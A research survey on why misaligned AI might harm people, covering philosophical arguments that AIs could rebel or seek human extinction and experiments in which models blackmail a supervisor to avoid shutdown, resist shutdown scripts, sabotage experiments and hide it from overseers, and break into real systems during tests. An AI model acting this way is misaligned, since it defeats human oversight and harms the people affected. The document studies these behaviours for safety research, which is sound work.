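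Macé and colleagues aren't confident that developers could keep spite out of an AI whose goals had otherwise gone wrong, but they think it is worth trying because some precautions take little effort, such as replacing contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. An AI that never retaliated might be easy to exploit, so developers would want it to punish others sometimes, but only when doing so served a purpose. If the precautions worked, a misaligned AI would at least be more likely to be indifferent to us than to wish us harm.

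### Would an AI be justified in resisting us?

An AI might also turn on people because of how they treat it. Cappelen and colleagues argue that harsh treatment could give even an AI with a moderate desire to survive a reason to fight. Goldstein suggests that the most likely outcome may be that states enslave AIs, which would give the AIs a powerful incentive to start a civil war.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that some AIs should be willing to rebel. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, is concerned with AIs whose moral standing is similar to a human's, perhaps because they are conscious and can suffer. He calls an AI safe if we can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match ours. His argument is short:

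1. Safe and aligned AIs can't reject their designers' values and rebel against oppression.
2. Any AI with humanlike moral standing should be able to do both.
3. So no AI with humanlike moral standing should be safe and aligned.

Schwitzgebel's main example is Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who wants only to serve the girl she belongs to. Klara is happy and hurts nobody. He thinks it would still be terribly wrong to make her, because her makers would be creating a slave who couldn't want freedom. In his view, a person should recognise her own worth, whether or not this makes her happier. He accepts that classical utilitarians, who care only about pleasure and suffering, will probably disagree.

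The first premise is true only if "safe" is defined very strictly. Schwitzgebel says a soldier might admirably die to save a child's life but would be mistaken to die to save a child's left hand, and that a fully safe AI would have to sacrifice itself even for the hand. Most people worried about extinction could accept an AI that refused orders, quit its job or fought off an attacker, as long as it would never try to destroy humanity. Such an AI could still have self-respect, which doesn't require being willing to exterminate its oppressors' entire species.

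Schwitzgebel doesn't recommend creating many AIs that might rebel. We could instead build only AIs that clearly lack humanlike moral standing, and make those as obedient as we like. He would also allow an exception if a safe and aligned AI person were the only way to save humanity.

An AI that rebels to be free uses harm as a means, so it has no reason to keep fighting once it is secure. An AI that wants revenge values the harm itself, so it may keep fighting after it has won. During the war, we might be unable to tell which one we were facing. If we offered both of them rights, the first might make peace, but the second might accept the rights and still want revenge.

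### Could an AI conclude that humanity should end?

An AI could also want humanity to die out because it was trying to do the right thing. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro considers AIs that follow deontology, an ethics in which some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results. Many versions have strong rules against harming people, and these rules could make human extinction attractive to an AI even though they make deontology look like a good choice for one.

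Many deontologists think the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons to benefit them. Suppose an AI counts harms ten times as heavily as benefits, and considers a life with 30 units of good and 5 of bad. Most people would be glad to have such a life. The AI values creating it at 30 − (10 × 5) = −20, so by its values it would be wrong to have a child who would live that life. If nearly all lives are like this, its values imply that nobody should have children. The philosopher David Benatar reaches a similar conclusion, partly by arguing that most lives are very bad, and accepts that it would be better if humans died out.

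An AI that believed this might simply refuse to help people have children, or switch itself off. D'Alessandro replies that its makers would then probably replace it. An AI that expected people to use it, or a modified version of it, to settle other galaxies might feel responsible for all the suffering in the lives it helped to create. Some deontologists think we may do a lesser wrong now to stop ourselves from doing a much greater one later. On that view, the AI could justify disabling or killing about 10¹⁰ people to avoid helping to create 10²³ or more.

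An AI with stricter rules against killing might sterilise everybody, or persuade us to stop having children. Persuasion could still lead to coercion, because the AI might need to convince only a few leaders who could pressure or force everyone else. D'Alessandro thinks extinction could be a tragedy even if people chose it after a superhumanly persuasive campaign, much as a suicide can be a tragedy when someone is ill or under pressure.

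Other versions of deontology are dangerous for different reasons. Some philosophers deny that more deaths are worse than fewer. One proposal is to choose whom to save by a lottery in which each group's chance is proportional to its size. An AI that followed this rule would have a one in three chance of choosing extinction if its options were to lose half of humanity or all of it.

D'Alessandro points out that if developers gave an AI an absolute rule against killing people, it would be unable to do anything, because almost every act has some chance of killing someone. Any cut-off for acceptable risk would be arbitrary. This is a real problem for a general theory of risk, but a rule against deliberately ending humanity seems easier to apply, because it would rarely be unclear whether an act broke it.

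The argument also depends on the AI following a moral theory whatever it recommends. If most people learned that their moral theory recommended human extinction, they would conclude that something was wrong with the theory. D'Alessandro agrees, but he doubts that we can rely on an AI to have the same common sense. His worry is strongest for an AI built around one formal theory. An AI that learned its ethics from a wide range of human writing would also have learned that people are usually horrified by such a conclusion, though it might not share their horror.

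This AI would seek our extinction without hating us. It would want to prevent suffering, or to avoid doing wrong itself, and it would prefer us to die out painlessly. Offering it more resources wouldn't answer its objection to our having children, so in that respect it would be as hard to bargain with as a hostile AI. A good argument might answer the objection, and so might much better lives, since at some point the good in them would outweigh the bad even as the AI weighs them.

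### When does a means work like an end?

An AI might want people gone only because they could build a rival to it. While it had that reason, it would hunt for survivors as thoroughly as an AI that hated people. Unlike the AI that hated people, it would stop if it found a better way to prevent rivals, such as controlling every chip factory. But if it thought any group of survivors might eventually rebuild those factories out of its sight, it would have reason to keep hunting as long as anyone survived.

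*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AI might also have an instrumental reason to change its own final goals, for example to make its threats more believable or to resist blackmail. The change would help only if others could see at least part of the AI's goals.

An AI that cares only about paperclips could choose to become vengeful if doing so deterred enough attacks. Suppose it expects to make 100 paperclips, but there is a 50% chance of an attack that would destroy 40 of them. On average it will have 80. If it rewrites itself to want revenge and lets its enemies inspect the result, the chance of an attack falls to 10%, but an attack would now reduce its total by 70, because it would use resources that could have made another 30 paperclips to retaliate. Its average rises to 93, so it would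 make the change. From then on, it would want its attackers to suffer even when that meant fewer paperclips. If the change reduced the chance of an attack only to 40%, its average would be 72, and it would do better to stay as it was.

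## What do experiments show about why AI models do harm?

AI models sometimes do harm in tests, and researchers can look for the reason by changing the test and running it again. A model that does harm only to complete a task would probably stop when the task no longer calls for it, while a model that does harm for its own sake would probably continue.

### Would an AI use blackmail to keep its job?

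In a 2025 study called *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic gave models jobs at a fictional company, with a goal to pursue and access to the company's emails. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes the study's most famous scenario. Claude 4, one of Anthropic's own models, could infer from the emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Although nobody had told it to hurt anyone, it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

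The study looked at two possible reasons for such behaviour. The company's new strategy might conflict with the goal it had given the model, or the company might be about to replace the model. Both could trigger harmful acts, according to bdtechtalks in *Key lessons from Anthropic's 'agentic misalignment' study*, and the researchers found such acts across 16 models from several companies. Some models resorted to blackmail when the threat of replacement was the only trigger. Claude Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate, which Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* puts at 96%.

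In another, deadlier scenario, an executive was trapped in a room with falling oxygen and temperature, and the models often let the executive die by not reporting the emergency. The original researchers called this situation "highly improbable", according to *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a later paper on AI agents that cover up crimes.

A model that resorts to blackmail because its goal clashes with its employer's is in a comparative conflict. Blackmail to avoid replacement is harder to interpret, because the model could value survival for its own sake or as a means to another goal. Neither the clash of goals nor the wish to avoid replacement involves ill will towards the supervisor.

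Critics said that the researchers had practically asked for this behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* quotes one of them, Wyatt Walls, on a test of the model's instructions. The test suggested that the self-preservation depended on a single line about the model's ability to continue pursuing its goals. Walls thought the line's hint was fairly obvious, but he also worried that one line could make so much difference, because many real instructions will be badly written. Mowshowitz added that people will routinely give models instructions like this.

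That prediction may be too pessimistic. According to Fortune (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that scheming and sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared without language stressing the importance of the goal, and that businesses almost never use such language. But the line contained nothing about harming anyone, so if it did cause the blackmail, it did so by making the model give its task higher priority.

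### Has the blackmail stopped?

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. The company had considered two explanations for the earlier failures. Its later training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, or the behaviour might have come from the model's initial training on text and survived the later training. Anthropic now thinks the second is largely right. Most of its safety training at the time consisted of ordinary conversations, in which the model had no tools and could only reply.

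Attempts to fix the problem also give evidence about its cause. Training a model on examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advised a user facing a moral dilemma. In another experiment, training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

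Stories about admirable AIs contain no new information about how to avoid replacement. If they make a model less likely to use blackmail, the blackmail probably depended partly on how the model represented its own character, as well as on what it could gain.

The perfect scores may be less impressive than they look. In its report on Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld the full results of the blackmail, murder and framing tests because the model had often said that it was being tested. Anthropic suspected that the model also knew this when it didn't say so, and did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency.

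*Agentic Misalignment* has been public since 2025, so newer models may recognise its scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on prompting models to reason about ethics, repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios with models from several companies. All of them clearly refused to commit espionage. In the blackmail scenario, some answers hit the length limit before the model had finished refusing. The paper concludes that a real test would need harder, less well-known scenarios.

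There is also some direct evidence that passing a test in familiar situations doesn't ensure that a model will behave well in unfamiliar ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the test, but Anthropic found that it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models did in situations far from that training.

### Do models resist shutdown because they want to survive?

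Blackmail isn't a very clean test of a desire to survive, because it requires a victim with a secret. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test in 2025. It gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. In Thorstad's summary of the full study of 13 models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs.

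Instructions to allow the shutdown greatly reduced resistance in most models. A warning from the user reduced it to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. A much stronger warning, that shutdown had priority over any other instruction, brought Grok 4 down to 2%. But Palisade also varied where the warning appeared, and Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports a case in which stricter instructions raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%. Palisade thought unclear instructions might explain some of the resistance but couldn't explain all of it.

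Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version.

| What the model was told | Runs in which it accepted the shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (the shutdown notice comes as a surprise) | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
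| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Solve the problems, then shut down once you have finished | 100% |

The 7% failure rate looks worse than it is because the researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in the answers early or save them. Whenever the model failed to comply in the second version, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or not losing its work.

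The last two rows are the most useful evidence about motive. Gemini resisted only when shutdown would have kept it from finishing the problems. If it had valued its survival for its own sake, we would expect it to resist at least sometimes when it faced permanent replacement, or when it had finished its work and only its survival was at stake. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in these two versions, over 500 runs each. But a thousand runs without resistance can't rule out a resistance rate of up to about 0.3%, and the researchers say that a mild preference for survival might exist.

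The researchers see the original behaviour as a risk of accidents from unclear instructions, not as strong evidence that the model had an agenda of its own. One commenter on the post replied that this misses the point, because the model had inferred that shutdown would prevent it from completing its task, which is exactly the reasoning behind instrumental convergence. In the commenter's view, the model complied only because it gave instructions higher priority. One of the researchers answered that a model which avoids shutdown to finish one particular task needn't have a general tendency to preserve itself.

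I'd side with neither completely, because each is right about a different claim.

Bostrom's argument depends only on the reasoning the commenter describes, not on a survival instinct. But a tendency that disappears when the user adds a clear instruction is much weaker than the one Bostrom expects, and Thorstad adds that nothing in Palisade's test could have caused significant harm. The commenter's best point is that developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance.

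### What do the tests of 2026 models add?

Researchers at the University of California found that models sometimes protected other models from shutdown, though the prompts did not stress the importance of any goal. Fortune describes one case in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism after friendly interactions with that model. In a second Fortune article (2026), the researchers suggested that models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

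If that is right, some resistance to human control comes from something like kindness. A model that cared about other AIs for their own sake would still be in conflict with anyone who wanted to switch them off.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found a similar motive when they tested newer models from six companies in simulated jobs. In one scenario, an AI research agent had objected to an experiment because it might remove another model's ability to say it withdrew its consent, and the project's leaders had overruled the objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from its overseers in 11 of them. Most of the 11 other models never hid what they did, but they blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 2 to 13 of their 20 runs.

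In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asked an AI assistant to help close it down. The files showed that he had paid himself $35,000, which he wanted to hide from the investors. In one run, GPT-5.5 refused to fake the board's approval, but it sent the investors his misleading figures and removed the payment from the records. In another, it passed the evidence to a lawyer and warned the investors, after the founder had told it to stop. Neither run involved hostility on the model's part. It harmed the investors by obeying the founder, and when it defied him, it did so to protect them.

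Lynch and colleagues looked for failures and adjusted the scenarios until they found some, so their figures don't measure how often models behave like this at work. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It concealed its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, which is too small a difference to show that suspecting a test affected its behavior.

### Do models behave like this outside invented scenarios?

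Some recent incidents affected real people, which weakens the objection that all this happens in contrived stories. Lynch and colleagues mention an AI agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer who maintained the library rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into accepting it. This incident, which no researcher scripted, is fairly close to the blackmail scenario.

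The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was similarly surprised by Claude Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cybersecurity safeguards were switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

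In four other incidents, Claude models broke into real systems during security tests run with an outside company. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no other cases as serious. Most of those transcripts had nothing to do with hacking, so we can't divide four by 481 million to get the risk.

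A model that believes nothing in a scenario is real can look safer than it is in one test and more malicious than it is in another. The usual worry, as in the blackmail scenario, is that a model behaves well because it thinks someone is watching. In these four incidents, a model could have done harm because it believed what it had been told and thought that no real person was affected.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames the incidents partly on poor security and partly on two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harmful things in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault is very close to what Bostrom feared, on a small scale, and nothing in the paper suggests that the models wanted to hurt anyone. However, this is a company's account of its own products, and the models' task was to break into computers, so some harmful behaviour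 was close to what they had been asked to do.

### Can training make a model hostile?

The strongest evidence for hostile goals comes from models that express hostility toward humans, such as the ones Betley and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further on a small set of examples) on insecure code. This effect is called emergent misalignment because the hostility emerges from training that has nothing to do with humans or AI.

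Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and looked for its cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance. They then asked it 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent towards humans or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. Training on bad advice in any one field made the model broadly malicious. After learning bad advice about cars, for example, it answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

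The leading explanation is that the model has learned to play a character. A language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of people, including villains, and later training teaches it to play a helpful assistant. A villain is more likely than a helpful assistant to knowingly give terrible advice, so training the model on terrible advice about cars makes it more likely to play a villain on other subjects too.

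Wang and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of separate features. They compared the features before and after the fine-tuning. One feature that had become more active seemed to represent a toxic character. When they strengthened it in the ordinary GPT-4o, the model became malicious, and when they weakened it in the fine-tuned models, the malice decreased. This is better evidence than a correlation, because they changed the feature and then saw the behaviour change.

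The researchers also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which the model sees only a score for each answer. A score contains far less information than thousands of written examples, which suggests that the model already had a villainous persona and training only had to select it. Some of these models referred to a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

Researchers still produced emergent misalignment in 2026, but less consistently than the early reports implied. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that it varies from one question to another, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning can partly predict where it will appear. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds that fine-tuning on insecure code may damage a model's ability to keep characters distinct. If so, some of the hostility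 comes from a breakdown in the model's role-playing, not just a change of role.

### Is hostile talk a hostile goal?

A model that says humans should be enslaved doesn't necessarily want to enslave them. It may be playing a role. A truly hostile AI would give something up to harm people. Wang and colleagues graded answers to questions, which can't show whether a model would do that. Taylor's proposed experiments on spite would come closer to testing it.

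Fine-tuning on only about 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the hostility in a model trained on insecure code. This suggests that the hostility was not deeply rooted, but it doesn't prove that the model had no hostile goal, since today's models can do little to protect their goals from retraining.

But a model playing a character can do real damage if it has access to tools. A model that consistently played a villain, in conversation and at work, would choose harmful actions because they were harmful, and it would make little practical difference to its victims that it had no hostile final goal. The role-play objection is therefore much better as an explanation of where the hostility comes from than as a reason to ignore it.

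Wang and colleagues got the strongest effects from bad answers they had deliberately generated for training. Fine-tuning on text written by people made models broadly malicious only if they had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. Models that learned to cheat on real programming tasks, a problem developers see in practice, didn't become broadly malicious, but they did more to undermine oversight.

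### How far can we rule out dangerous goals?

None of these experiments can show that a model has no dangerous goal, because a model could have one that no test has brought out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues instead that the company's models probably can't do much in secret, that the harm to expect from their known faults is low, and that they are very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed fault that affects their behaviour everywhere. It also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic nevertheless raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

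METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

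The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but the reviewers say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic mostly agrees about the limits of the evidence, and accepts in *Teaching Claude why* that its audits can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

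If a model is safe mainly because it can't do great harm, each more capable model needs a new argument that it is safe. Experiments that find no hostility in the new model would be only part of that argument, since the models that broke into real computers seem to have done so just to complete a task.
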